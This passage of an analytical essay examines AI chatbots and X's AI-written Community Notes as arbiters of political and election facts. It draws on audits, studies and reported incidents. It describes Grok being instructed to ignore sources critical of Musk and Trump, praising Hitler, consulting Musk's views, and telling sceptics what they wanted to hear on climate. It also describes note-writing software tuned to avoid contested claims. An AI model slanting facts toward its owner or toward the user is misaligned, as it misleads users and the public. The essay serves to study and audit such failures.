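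Some propaganda reaches models through their training data. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) links state-controlled media in that data to how models discuss politics. Commercial models gave more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Messing, a co-author, notes that those tests date from 2023 and 2024, and reports that newer models complete phrases from state media considerably more often than the older ones did. This shows that the newer models have memorised more of the text, but not that it influences their answers more. Readers cannot trace this influence through a link in the answer, as they can with a planted page.

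### Questions with a false detail

A manipulator can also get users to ask questions that contain a false premise. For example, a post could persuade thousands of users to ask Grok why a county counted more ballots than it has voters, when it did not.

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, measured how much false premises in questions reduce chatbots' accuracy. Over two weeks in February 2026, they asked six chatbots multiple-choice questions about each day's BBC News stories. Models that scored 88–96% on well-formed questions fell to 19–70% when the researchers subtly altered a fact in the question. The most vulnerable model accepted the invented detail 64% of the time.

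NPR, by contrast, found that chatbots usually rejected loaded questions, but it used prominent falsehoods that NewsGuard had already investigated. Suzgun and colleagues changed details of real events, so nobody would have published a correction. The ballot question is closer to theirs, since the ballot count is right and the voter total was once an official figure.

Noticing the error didn't guarantee a good answer. The model that detected the most false premises, 80%, came second in accuracy on the altered questions. The most accurate model detected only 59% but was better at finding the right source. The test set was small and in English, and real users make different mistakes from those researchers invent, so the exact percentages matter less than the size of the drop.

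### When xAI changed Grok's instructions

An owner can change an AI's answers to every user at once, whereas a page planted by an outsider affects one subject and can be rebutted by someone else. The clearest example is Grok in 2025, and most of what is known about why its answers changed comes from its owner, xAI.

In February 2025, users found that Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had added the instruction without approval, and the company removed it. The instruction interfered with an AI arbiter about as directly as possible, because it excluded evidence on a factual question based on whom that evidence would embarrass.

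On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to the prompt of its bot on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

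The July failure, by contrast, followed changes that xAI had made deliberately. Musk had complained about Grok's answers and announced an improved version, and the published prompt now included an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed outdated code upstream of the bot. It said the code had been active for 16 hours and had made Grok echo users' extremist posts. That same month, the company had to stop Grok 4 from looking up Musk's opinions before answering.

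The New York Times reported a smaller episode from that July that reveals more about ownership. Asked about the biggest threat to Western civilisation, Grok named misinformation and disinformation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning, and the next day's version named low fertility rates. The question is a matter of opinion, so neither answer was false. But Musk could just as quickly have ordered a change to how Grok weighs county records against posts on X.

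xAI says that employees acting alone made the first two changes and that the third had unintended effects. Outsiders can't confirm this. They discovered the changes mainly because the results were so crude. A subtler instruction, such as one to treat one party's election officials as less reliable, might have stayed in place for months.

### Audits of political slant in 2026

The best available audit, *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026), looks for quiet changes of this kind. It used 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems. In most of them, a simulated user gradually revealed a political view, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Two AI models scored the replies from 0 to 10. This design can detect a system that tells different users different things, which a questionnaire would miss.

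Climate change is the most relevant of the five topics, because evidence can settle whether people are causing it. A score of 10 matches the scientific consensus.

| System | User revealed no view | Strong sceptic | Strongly accepts the science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10.00 | 9.98 | 10.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.84 | 9.82 | 9.94 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 10.00 | 9.97 | 10.00 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 10.00 | 9.97 | 10.00 |
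| Gemma 4 | 10.00 | 9.47 | 10.00 |
| Grok 4.3 | 9.64 | 6.78 | 8.35 |

Four systems gave nearly the same answer to everyone. Google's Gemma avoided taking a position in almost half of its replies to sceptics. Grok answered them, but most of its replies played down the severity of warming, and around a quarter took the sceptic's side outright. Pressing Grok for a direct answer moved it towards the consensus by 0.85 points each time, so a sceptic who asked only once would have received the answer furthest from the consensus.

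Timoneda also compared how two versions of Grok answered a values question about abortion, on a scale where 10 means legal in all cases. In February 2026, Grok 3's answers to scripted users with strongly liberal views averaged 9.2. By July, Grok 4.3's answers to the same users averaged between 3.9 and 4.7, though it still accommodated conservatives. Both versions often declined to answer. When refusals count as neutral, the overall average fell only from 5.10 to 4.72, so an audit that reported only the average would have missed the change. The comparison can't establish whether xAI intended it.

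These tests used the API for Grok and the other commercial models, so Grok's bot on X may behave differently. Two of the tested systems also did the scoring, but each one's scores alone gave the same main results. A human coder's scores matched theirs reasonably well but not perfectly.

Other audits are harder to interpret. Seven of the eight models tested in role-playing scenarios for *PoliticsBench* (2026) leaned left. Grok's average was slightly right of neutral, but its answers varied so much that the difference wasn't statistically significant. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by Forum AI in which four chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time. That figure combines too many faults to be informative. It is more useful to know that nearly 36% of the answers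 contained at least one factual error.

A model's political slant also differs from bias in its verdicts. Renault and his co-authors found that Grok rated Republicans' posts inaccurate more often than Democrats', despite its owner's politics. To test an arbiter for bias, auditors would need matched pairs of factual claims that differ only in which party they help.

Governments can influence owners too. Mediaweek's *Chinese AI chatbots push pro-China propaganda to Western users* (2026) reports that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time in a NewsGuard audit. The audit used only ten claims, and some of the failures may be due to training data as well as deliberate policy. But Timoneda points out that Chinese rules require generated content to uphold "core socialist values", which gives developers a strong reason not to contradict the state.

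### How the companies answer

The companies offer written rules and their own tests as reassurance. xAI, now SpaceXAI, publishes Grok's system prompts, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec and uses its section on politics to tell its models not to have an agenda. As Timoneda describes the tests, OpenAI writes about 500 prompts in five versions with different political slants and grades the answers for bias. Anthropic asks its own and competitors' models to argue opposing positions, then scores how even-handedly they argue and how often they refuse.

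Both tests vary the question but not the person asking, and each consists of a single exchange. This may be why their results differ from Timoneda's. On abortion, GPT-5.5 gave strongly liberal users strongly liberal answers and strongly conservative users answers near the middle. Claude refused nearly everyone but took a position in 35% of its replies to strong conservatives. A model could pass its developer's test and still treat users unequally in these ways. The developers' tests are useful, but they would be more persuasive if outsiders chose the questions.

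Google told NPR that it disagreed with the test's method because many of the answers counted as failures gave useful context and links. It also said the questions were rare and unrepresentative. Anthropic said that Claude is designed to note when claims are disputed or sources conflict. SpaceXAI did not respond. Google's objection to the questions has some merit, since half of them assumed that a falsehood was true, but people who have just read a false story are likely to ask that kind of question.

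### What an outsider can check

Published prompts are an improvement on secret ones. When a line about political incorrectness appeared in Grok's prompt, anyone could read it. But a prompt only partly determines an answer, and xAI itself attributed the trouble in July to other code. Nobody outside the company can confirm that the published prompt is the one in use, or see which answers training has made more likely.

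Community Notes is much more open. X publishes its scoring code and, after 48 hours, the notes and ratings, so a third party can recalculate whether a note should have been shown.

| What someone might want to check | Community Notes on X | Grok on X |
|---|---|---|
| The rules | Scoring code | System prompts, but not the training |
| What went into one decision | All the ratings, two days later | Links, if the reply gives any |
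| Whether the rules produced the result | Run the code on the ratings | Ask again and compare the answers |
| How an earlier version behaved | Run the old code on the old data | Ask the old model, if it is still available |

The difference in the last row affects what researchers can check. Timoneda could compare two versions of Grok only because conversations with Grok 3 had already been saved, and nobody can query that version now. With Community Notes, by contrast, Wack and Warren could trace why X never displays confirming notes to two lines of settings, and researchers can still replay years of ratings under different rules, as Laprevotte did.

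Checking the notes takes a lot of computing power. Selvam and colleagues used a server with a terabyte of memory and needed up to 100 hours to run all their experiments. A university or large newsroom could do this, but ordinary readers have to trust whoever does. The data also don't show who controls an anonymous account. Bridging systems aren't necessarily as open as X's, either. Truong and colleagues had to study X because neither Meta nor TikTok gave access to its data or algorithm.

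Open data also helps attackers, who can use the files that let researchers recalculate a decision to estimate how the system would treat particular notes and accounts. The 48-hour delay makes this harder, because nobody outside X can see the latest ratings, but Selvam and colleagues conclude that X can't remove the advantage without giving up its commitment to open data. They favour keeping the data open because it also allowed them to find the weakness and design a defence. Closing it would make outside attacks harder to plan, but interference by X would also be harder to detect.

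Publishing the code doesn't stop X from changing it, either. The company sets the threshold, decides who may rate and chooses which ratings to discard. It could weaken the notes on one kind of claim without changing any individual note, for instance by requiring more ratings from groups that seldom see such claims. Someone who uses the notes because they distrust Musk's control of Grok is still relying on Musk's company. This weakness may now extend to the writing of notes, since Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X’s Community Notes* reports that a few automated accounts produce half of them. As long as X keeps publishing its code and ratings, outsiders could identify a biased rule and calculate which notes it had hidden. If X introduced the rule on election night, they would get the ratings they needed two days later.

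## When AI writes the notes and people rate them

X's AI Note Writer programme combines the two systems by having software draft Community Notes, which human raters judge under the same formula as notes that people write. When X announced the programme, it promised "AI helping humans. Humans still in charge", as The Week's *A new era for fact checking on social media* (2025) reported. A model can draft a correction to the ballot post within minutes, and raters from both camps can stop a wrong draft before the public sees it. But raters can judge only the notes that reach them, so much depends on who chooses the posts, writes the drafts and withdraws the weak ones.

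### How posts reach the AI writers

People can write a note on any post, but AI writers must choose posts from four feeds that X supplies. Miller and colleagues, who all work on Community Notes for X's parent company, SpaceXAI, describe the feeds as of June 2026. A post enters a feed when users signal that they doubt it. The clearest signal is a request made through X's "Request a Community Note" feature, which also lets users suggest a source. X considers whether a person's earlier requests led to useful notes. It also counts indirect signs of doubt, including replies such as "@grok is this true?"

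| Feed | Signal required | Posts a day | Median age of post | Share of posts with a displayed human note that the feed contained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Several note requests | 428 | 10.1 hours | 24.3% |
| Large | Several note requests | 2,308 | 10.0 hours | 52.5% |
| XL | One note request | 6,489 | 8.8 hours | 70.3% |
| XXL | One indirect sign of doubt | 24,389 | 3.1 hours | 73.4% |

Someone who asks Grok about the ballot post therefore nominates it for a note, probably without knowing it. That one question can put the post in the XXL feed, which receives a tenth of its posts within nine minutes of their publication. A higher proportion of posts in the smaller feeds end up with a displayed note, but by the time a typical post reaches those feeds, many of its readers have already seen it.

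### Entry tests and quotas

To run an AI note writer, a developer needs an X account. The account must have a verified email address and phone number and can't already be a Community Notes contributor. Before raters see any of the new writer's notes, X's software tests the 50 most recent ones. At least 95% must contain working links, and at least 98% must pass a filter for harassment and abuse. A model called ClaimOpinion, which X trained on past ratings, then predicts whether raters will think each note addresses the post's claim without adding an opinion. At least 30% of the notes must score above the bottom 20% of displayed notes, and no more than 30% may score as low as the bottom 5%.

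None of these tests checks whether a note is true. A note on the ballot post could link to the county's April page, use neutral language and still give the wrong voter total. The tests are also fairly easy to pass. Of the 65 accounts that began them, only five failed on ClaimOpinion. Another 13 never submitted enough notes, 15 passed but then published nothing, and the remaining 32 submitted notes to raters.

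After that, each account's daily quota depends on its hit rate. X subtracts the number of notes that raters rejected from the number it displayed, then divides by the total number of notes, including undecided ones. A writer with 14 displayed notes, four rejected and 82 undecided has a hit rate of 10%, which allows 50 notes a day. A rate of 5% allows 15, and 20% or more allows the maximum of 500. If raters reject eight of a writer's last ten decided notes, the limit falls to two. Under this formula, an AI writer with the average human record would get the usual minimum of five a day, because raters reject nearly as many human notes as X displays, among those with enough ratings to judge.

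Access to posts works similarly. Every approved writer can use the Small feed, but the larger feeds require at least 100 notes, a hit rate of at least 5% and a rejection rate of no more than 10%. For the XXL feed, a writer must also have at least 100 more displayed notes than rejected ones over 90 days.

X labels AI notes in purple text on the rating form and on each note's details page. Raters know that software wrote the note about the April figure, but a reader who sees it only under the post may not. The same display rule applies to every note, but the quota formula gives AI writers a reason to avoid contested claims. The formula mostly excludes undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so choosing an obscure post does little harm to a writer's quota. An accurate note that attracts 200 ratings and divides the camps counts against the writer.

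### The ballot post in X's own software

X's own AI writer, the Community Writer, is by far the largest user of the feeds. If the ballot post entered the XXL feed, the software would first estimate whether any note on it was likely to be displayed. It does this with a small neural network that uses the post's text, its views and reposts, and how earlier notes on the same author fared. In June 2026 the network kept 17.1% of XXL posts. A post about a small county could be rejected simply because too few people had seen it to provide the roughly ten ratings a note needs to be displayed. The software skips this step for the Small feed, where several people have already asked for a note.

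Two models, Grok 4.20 and CN Grok, then research the post separately using the web and X. Grok 4.20 follows detailed instructions, while CN Grok is a version that X trained on past Community Notes to write what raters tend to find helpful. Either model can return no draft if the post doesn't seem misleading or the sources are too poor. Otherwise, each writes up to three drafts. One draft might say that the county's elections are secure, and another might explain that the voter total dates from April. ClaimOpinion picks the best draft from each model, and it should choose the one about April because that draft answers the claim and offers no opinion.

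Several filters then check the chosen drafts. Another version of Grok predicts whether raters will find the note helpful, with a lower threshold when more users have requested a note. A second filter compares the draft with 100 of the Community Writer's recent successes and 100 of its recent failures. If the post includes a picture or video, the software also compares screenshots of the post and the cited page, to block notes that describe an image as old when the source doesn't contain the same image.

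Most drafts do not pass the filters. Over four weeks in June, the Community Writer drafted notes for 76,787 posts from the XXL feed and submitted notes on 8,981 of them. X displayed notes on 946 of these.

After submitting a note, the software retrieves its ratings every 60 seconds, grouped by whether the raters fall on the left, middle or right of the viewpoint scale, and predicts whether the note will succeed. It can delete a note after three or four ratings if the note looks very likely to fail, and from the fifth rating on it needs less certainty to do so. If a note survives without qualifying for display, the models may draft a different version an hour later, and again after three hours.

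If three raters on one side like the April note and two on the other side reject it, the software might delete it within minutes of the fifth rating. This saves volunteers from rating a note that will probably fail, but later raters, who might have been more open to the county's records, never see it.

X built almost every stage of the Community Writer to predict whether X will display a note, and X doesn't display notes that divide raters with opposing viewpoints, however accurate the notes are. This design therefore likely steers the software away from contested political facts. There was little sign in the 2026 midterms that the software had overcome this problem. Political Wire's *The Election Lies Are Already Starting On X* (2026) quotes Will Oremus of *The Atlantic*, who wrote shortly before the vote that even with AI writers, Community Notes was "stubbornly incapable of addressing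 most election-related falsehoods".

### What the programme has added

AI writers have greatly increased the supply of notes on other subjects. Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026 the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of displayed ones, while using 22% of raters' ratings. By those figures, it used about a quarter as many ratings per displayed note as other writers did. It also received 55% of all views of displayed notes, partly because it often wrote first. It was first on 60% of the posts where both it and another writer had proposed notes that remained up.

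The number of displayed notes from all writers rose by 86% between the four weeks before the programme began and the four weeks to 20 September 2026. AI probably explains most of the increase, since it now writes most of the displayed notes. But X also added the Gaussian scorer during that period, so some of the growth may come from notes qualifying for display more easily.

Among posts with a displayed note, 42% had proposals only from AI, 30% only from people, and 28% from both. Miller and colleagues infer from the first group that volunteers saw the AI's note, found it helpful and felt no need to write another. This must be true of some posts. On others, no volunteer may have wanted to write a note, in which case readers gained a correction they would not otherwise have had. The figures can't be used to distinguish these cases from posts where a person would have written a good note if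 the AI had not written one first.

### Do raters prefer notes by AI?

The best independent test is *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026). The two MIT researchers, who have also published with members of X's team, built their own AI note writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. They compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

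They turned ratings into numbers as X does, and used X's viewpoint factors to divide raters into three groups. Their statistical model allowed for some raters being more generous, and some notes being better, than others. It gives the following average ratings, converted here to a scale of 0 to 100.

| Raters | Human notes | AI notes | AI advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 75.4 | 84.9 | 9.5 |
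| Centrist | 78.5 | 88.3 | 9.8 |
| Right-leaning | 72.6 | 73.8 | 1.2 |

Centrists and left-leaning raters clearly preferred the AI's notes, but right-leaning raters hardly did. Notes that left-leaning raters like much more will not necessarily pass the bridging test more often. If scoring fit a straight line between the left and right groups, the AI's advantage at the neutral midpoint would be about five points, half of what centrists alone gave it. The line would also be steeper for the AI's notes, because their average gap between left and right is about 11 points, compared with three for human notes. Human notes may be less balanced than their small gap suggests, because some lean left and others right, which cancels out in the average.

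Raters on the far right may have preferred human notes. When the model treats viewpoint as a continuous scale, the AI's advantage disappears at a viewpoint factor of about +0.55 and reverses beyond that. The exact crossing point depends on the curve that Li and Bakker chose, but the advantage declines towards the right in all four of their models. The size of the advantage among centrists is less certain. It falls to 6.6 points in a version that allows for differences between posts instead of between notes.

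Raters found the AI's notes less opinionated and better sourced, based on the reasons they selected. The AI's advantage was largest for text-only posts, and it did well on health and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources are easy to find. It had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. These results are encouraging for a text post about voter numbers, if the county's records are accessible.

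### Why X displayed fewer of the preferred notes

Despite the better ratings, X displayed only 13.07% of Li and Bakker's AI notes, compared with 18.02% of the human ones. The AI notes were also rejected less often, at 1.12% against 4.13%, so more of them remained undecided. This seems to be mainly because they came late. An AI writer had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, while a person could write immediately. On posts with both kinds of note, 66.0% of the human notes came before the AI's. The median AI note received 22 ratings and the median human note 51.

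This difference matters because the scoring formula penalizes notes with fewer ratings. Suppose two notes have the same mean residual of 0.50, which is the support left after accounting for raters' generosity and viewpoints. Under the shrinkage formula that Laprevotte derived, the note with 51 ratings would score 0.43, high enough to be displayed, while the note with 22 would score 0.36 and stay hidden.

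Li and Bakker corrected for this by keeping only the ratings from people who had rated every note on a given post. They then reran X's scoring algorithm on those 13,721 ratings. Each note on a post now had the same raters, so early notes no longer benefited from a larger audience. The AI's notes scored 0.21 on average, compared with 0.18 for human notes. The difference was statistically significant but small compared with the 0.40 a note needs to be displayed.

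Of the AI's notes, 2.40% would qualify for display, compared with 1.89% of human notes. This difference could easily be due to chance. Both figures are low because the correction left only about eight ratings per note. The correction also can't remove every effect of timing, since someone who has already read a human note may judge the AI's note differently, and the data doesn't record which one they read first.

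*AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the American think tank R Street, seems to find the opposite on display rates. It covers 31,464 notes by 24 AI accounts from September 2025 to March 2026. X displayed 18.0% of them, about twice the 8.9% rate for human notes. The gap was wider on politics, where X displayed 15.8% of AI notes and 5.7% of human notes.

The studies probably conflict mostly because they counted different human notes. R Street included every human note on X, many of them on obscure posts or posts that needed no correction. Li and Bakker counted only human notes on posts that users had flagged and that their AI had also chosen. Human notes on those posts did twice as well as human notes in general. R Street's figures are therefore at least as much evidence that AI writers work on promising posts as that they write better notes.

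The human display rate of 8.9% also counts notes that X never displays. People marked 17.6% of their notes as confirming that a post was not misleading, and leaving those out would raise the rate to about 10.8%. The AI writers produced no confirming notes. R Street attributes this to the programming interface, but X's developer documentation lists confirming notes as valid. The quota offers a simpler explanation, since a note that X never displays can only lower a writer's hit rate.

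R Street also introduces a "verdict success rate", the share of notes X displayed among those that raters either approved or rejected. AI notes scored 88.8% and human notes 68.5%. The rate excludes notes that too few people rated, but it also excludes notes on which the camps disagreed, which is how accurate political notes usually fail. Rejected confirming notes lower the human figure here too. If the AI accounts were already deleting weak notes early, as the Community Writer did in June, the rate may also exclude some of their failures.

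Neither study measured accuracy. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) attributes the false draft about the Boston protest video to an AI writer with the alias Zesty Walnut Grackle. It also describes AI notes that called Donald Trump a private citizen or placed the end of his presidency in January 2021; raters did not approve them. Indicator's *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (November 2025) reports that Zesty led all contributors with 174 displayed notes out of 1,143. The leading human had 105 out of 443, a much higher rate. Raters caught the errors that CJR found, but their approval is still imperfect evidence that a note is right.

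### Six accounts that X runs

In May 2026, Indicator reported that eight AI accounts had written 50.3% of the notes displayed in the first three weeks of the month. It described the people behind such accounts as hobbyists and researchers. X's Keith Coleman told Indicator that "people clearly value notes from AI writers". The paper and code that Miller and colleagues published that autumn showed that X itself operated most of the successful accounts.

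*Briefing* (DiResta, 2026), written with Alexios Mantzarlis of Indicator, reports that in September six accounts using the Community Writer produced more than 90% of all AI notes and 55% of all displayed notes. Community Notes was meant partly to stop X from deciding what counts as misinformation. DiResta and Mantzarlis argue that X has taken back much of that power by becoming the main author of notes, although a diverse group of raters must still approve each one.

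They also doubt that better writing explains X's dominance. About 9% of all the notes the six accounts wrote, including deleted ones, reached Helpful status. Other leading AI writers did about as well, and some prolific human writers did better. X's greater advantages are access and scale. Its engineers can use Grok and search X without charge, and posts on X are among the most common sources in notes. In June the Community Writer produced about 240,000 drafts to get about 3,600 notes displayed, or 66 drafts per displayed note, and few volunteers could pay for that many.

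DiResta runs a small competing bot that looks for note requests about US elections. Access to posts on X costs money, so DiResta describes running such a bot as "paying to correct the lies that other people get paid to post". Several models sort the posts, draft notes and check one another's work, and DiResta then approves each note by hand. One submission addressed a false story that the Texas politician James Talarico had been hospitalised in a mental institution.

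Alex Mahadevan runs another outside AI writer, which covers US political misinformation and publishes a log of its decisions. Mahadevan explains in *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check* that it looks for fact-checks, government data, official records and reporting from major newsrooms, and declines most posts. That caution is reasonable in a fact-checker, but a narrow subject and few submissions make it hard to qualify for the larger feeds. A writer whose displayed notes exceed its rejected ones by 10% of its output would need to submit about 11 notes a day for three months to reach the XXL feed. In June, outside AI writers wrote 95% of their notes on posts from the Small and Large feeds, where the median post was about ten hours old.

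X responds to the charge of unfair advantage by saying that its writer follows the public rules. Miller and colleagues write that the Community Writer runs separately from SpaceXAI's internal systems and gets its material for notes only from the public interface. It faces the same entry tests, quotas and scoring formula as any other AI writer, and human raters still make the final decision on which notes are displayed. X has also released the code, the prompts and a list of the accounts involved, so outsiders can now identify the writer's notes and examine how the software produces them.

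This is a good answer to the suspicion that X secretly favours its own notes, but equal rules don't give everyone equal resources. The quota of 500 notes a day applies to each account, and the Community Writer submitted about 1,400 a day in June, so X needed at least three accounts. Other developers can also run several accounts if they can afford to. They may find X's advantage in training harder to match, because X prohibits developers from using its interface or content to train or fine-tune large general-purpose models, while CN Grok is a version of Grok that X trained on Community Notes data.

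Human approval also doesn't fully address the concern about power. Raters can block a note that X's software proposes, but they can't make the software write one, and they never see the drafts that its filters reject. If X instructed the Community Writer to avoid stories that embarrassed its owner, every displayed note could still be fair and accurate. Volunteers and outside bots could still cover the omitted stories, but how well they did so would depend on how many of them were left.

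### Does AI drive volunteers away?

Zhou and Hou estimated that volunteer participation dropped in the months after Grok arrived in March 2025, starting before X admitted any AI writers. Their estimate therefore concerns people asking Grok questions, not AI writing notes. X now treats some of those questions as requests for notes, so Grok may no longer reduce the demand that note writers see, but it could still reduce the number of people willing to write and rate notes.

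Other causes probably contributed too. Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may not survive AI*, from October 2025, reports that the number of people writing notes each month had mostly fallen that year. Only 29% of those who began in the first half of 2023 were still active two years later. People also shared the work unevenly long before bots joined, with the top 1% of authors writing nearly a third of all displayed notes in 2024.

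R Street found no sign that AI notes displaced human ones in the first seven months of AI writing. People wrote roughly 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month throughout, while AI output grew from 93 notes in September 2025 to 8,109 in February 2026. The human count seems to have held up since then. Miller and colleagues' June figures work out to about 58,000 notes proposed in four weeks by everyone other than X. But a steady count doesn't rule out displacement, because people might otherwise have written more, and the Community Writer was still expanding when R Street's data ended.

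The figures for displayed notes are less reassuring. If the number before the programme began is set at 100, the 86% increase took it to 186 by September 2026. X's accounts wrote 55% of the notes displayed that month, or about 102, which leaves about 84 for everybody else. Those 84 include notes by outside AI writers, so the number written by people fell by at least 16%. The exact figure is uncertain because the two sources cover slightly different dates, but it suggests that people are proposing about as many notes as before while X displays fewer of them.

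Competition for ratings could explain this. AI can produce many more notes, but the bridging test still needs human raters, who were scarce before AI arrived. In June, 54% of undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings. When X notifies contributors about notes to rate, it gives priority to its most successful writers, which makes good use of raters' time but leaves newcomers less likely to get the ratings they need. Faster writing also didn't shorten the wait for a decision in R Street's seven months of data, where the median time from submission was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 for human ones.

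Miller and colleagues answer that the Community Writer uses ratings more efficiently, and that volunteers may stay longer if more of their ratings lead to a displayed note. In June, 29% of ratings on its notes went to notes that X displayed, compared with 17% for the most successful human writers. R Street found a similar difference, with 304 ratings per displayed note for AI notes and 908 for human notes. Part of this difference comes from choosing subjects on which raters are likely to agree and deleting notes early, but raters still benefit from spending less time on notes that are never displayed.

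It is unknown whether that will keep people involved. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* observes that researchers know relatively little about why people volunteer corrections that will probably never be seen, for a company owned by a "mercurial billionaire". Some may enjoy judging notes, but others may rate mainly because X requires people to prove themselves as raters before they can write. If software usually writes the first note, people in the second group have less reason to join, and fewer people could be left to rate a growing number of drafts.

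X could test whether AI notes are replacing volunteers' notes by keeping all AI notes off a random sample of posts for several months. If people wrote successful notes on most of the posts that AI would have covered, AI would be replacing volunteers' work. If most of those posts went without a note, the 42% that now have only AI proposals would be a real gain in coverage.

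## Building cross-viewpoint agreement into the assistant

Raters can block an AI note writer's draft, but that doesn't necessarily change how the model writes the next one. A more ambitious design would train the model on the ratings so that it learns to give answers people with opposing views accept. An assistant trained this way could answer the ballot post within a minute, before anyone had rated the answer, in words both camps would probably approve.

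### Training on rater feedback

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, propose a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. Developers already train chatbots on human preferences, often by asking a small group of people which of two answers they like better. Li and colleagues, three of whom work on Community Notes at X, would use the ratings of the whole Community Notes community instead. Their method has four steps:

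1. A model drafts notes on a post.
2. Contributors with different viewpoints rate notes, and a second model, called the reward model, learns from these ratings to predict how various kinds of user would rate any draft.
3. Software combines the predicted ratings into an expected note score, which is the reward.
4. Training adjusts the first model so that high-scoring drafts become more likely, and the cycle repeats with new ratings.

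The two notes on the ballot post show why the reward is a note score. Their average ratings were equal, so training on averages would not teach a model to prefer either one. The specific note, which explained the April figure, had a higher note score than the one vouching for the county's elections, so a model trained on note scores would learn to write the specific kind.

Li and colleagues designed the method for notes, which people would still rate before the public saw them. Using it for an assistant's own replies is riskier, because each reply would appear based only on predicted approval.

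X has already deployed CN Grok, a version of Grok that it trained by a similar method on what raters had found helpful. According to Miller and colleagues, X intended the training to improve the model's research and judgement as well as its wording. They describe the training only in general terms, so outsiders can't tell how closely it follows the four steps. CN Grok needs only a short prompt, which includes the post, brief guidance on good notes and the sources that users suggested most often.

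It is also unclear how much the training helps, because Miller and colleagues compare whole writing systems, each with its own filters. When CN Grok and the ordinary Grok 4.20 both produce an acceptable draft, X submits CN Grok's, and on a random 10% of posts it may submit the other one too. X could come much closer to isolating the effect of the training by comparing the two notes' ratings on those posts, although the models also have different prompts.

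Feedback can change an answer without retraining the model. In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes. An experienced contributor requests a note, Grok drafts it, and raters suggest changes that Grok may adopt in a new version. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026) quotes X's Keith Coleman calling this "continuous learning from community feedback".

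*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studied the first three months, which produced 19,146 versions of notes on 10,600 posts. Grok was most likely to adopt suggestions that corrected a fact or added context. Notes generally became more helpful as Grok revised them, and suggestions that challenged a draft's main claim helped most. That result comes from only 285 revisions, but it suggests that raters respond to substance as well as style. But these notes reached Helpful status less often than notes written by people or AI alone, largely because too few people rated them. Most of the notes were on posts that had attracted no other note.

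### Supernotes and the simulated jury

Another approach saves computation by leaving the writing model unchanged and using predicted ratings only to choose among its drafts. *Supernotes* (De, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tried this on posts where contributors had proposed several notes but X had displayed none. One post announced that President Biden would cancel medical debt if re-elected. One proposed note said he lacked the authority, citing a Supreme Court ruling on student loans, and another described his administration's plan to keep medical debt off credit reports. The Supernote combined the two in neutral language.

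To produce it, GPT-4o-mini writes 100 drafts from different selections of the existing notes. Filters remove drafts that are opinionated, too long or contain new links. A simulated jury, drawn at random from X's real raters, then rates the rest. A neural network predicts each juror's rating from the post, the draft and two numbers that describe the juror's viewpoint and generosity. X's formula converts the predicted ratings into a note score, and the draft with the highest score is selected.

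The network learned from 2.1 million real ratings. In tests on notes it had not seen, its predictions scored 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On 70% of posts, the jury picked the note that real raters had scored highest, almost twice the rate of random guessing. On posts with more than three notes, it picked the top note 49% of the time.

The researchers drew each juror's rating at random according to its predicted probability, rather than always using the most likely rating. This cut the average error in the note scores from 0.16 to 0.09. Always using the most likely rating would give unanimous approval to a note that each juror had a 60% chance of liking.

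They then tested Supernotes on 42 Americans, half left-leaning and half right-leaning. Each person compared a Supernote with the best existing note on 12 of 100 posts, without knowing which was which.

| Measure | Supernote | Best existing note |
|---|---|---|
| Share of comparisons won | 75.2% | 24.8% |
| Average rating, from 0 to 1 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Note score under X's formula | 0.32 | 0.24 |

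In a follow-up, 20 participants preferred the Supernote to a randomly chosen draft 61.5% of the time, so the simulated jury improved on what the model achieved by summarising alone.

The comparison favoured the Supernotes, because the researchers kept only posts on which the simulated jury preferred the Supernote. The jury had scored all of these Supernotes above 0.40, the level X requires for display, but real people's ratings produced an average score of 0.32. Each note had only about five ratings, and X's formula pulls scores based on few ratings towards zero, which may explain part of the shortfall.

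Choosing the best of 100 predictions probably explains some of it too, because the software has often overrated the winning draft. If 100 equally good drafts had independent, normally distributed prediction errors with an average size of 0.09, the software would overrate the winner by about 0.28. The real effect is smaller because drafts on the same post resemble one another, but it grows as the software tries more drafts.

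The experiment also measured people's opinions of the notes, not the notes' accuracy. In the medical-debt example, applying a ruling on student loans to medical debt requires a legal argument, and the Supernote's argument came from an earlier note. The filters don't check whether a source supports the claim, though De and colleagues suggest adding such a check.

### Agreement among models and within groups

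Developers could also look for agreement among several models. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports tests of a panel of four models from different families that answered only when all four agreed. On one set of maths problems, the panel agreed on 85% of the questions and was right on 99.5% of those. On two tests of broader and more specialised knowledge, its unanimous answers were right only 76.9% and 70.2% of the time, because the models made some of the same errors. None of these tests was political, but four models that all read the same incorrect voter roll would also agree on a wrong answer.

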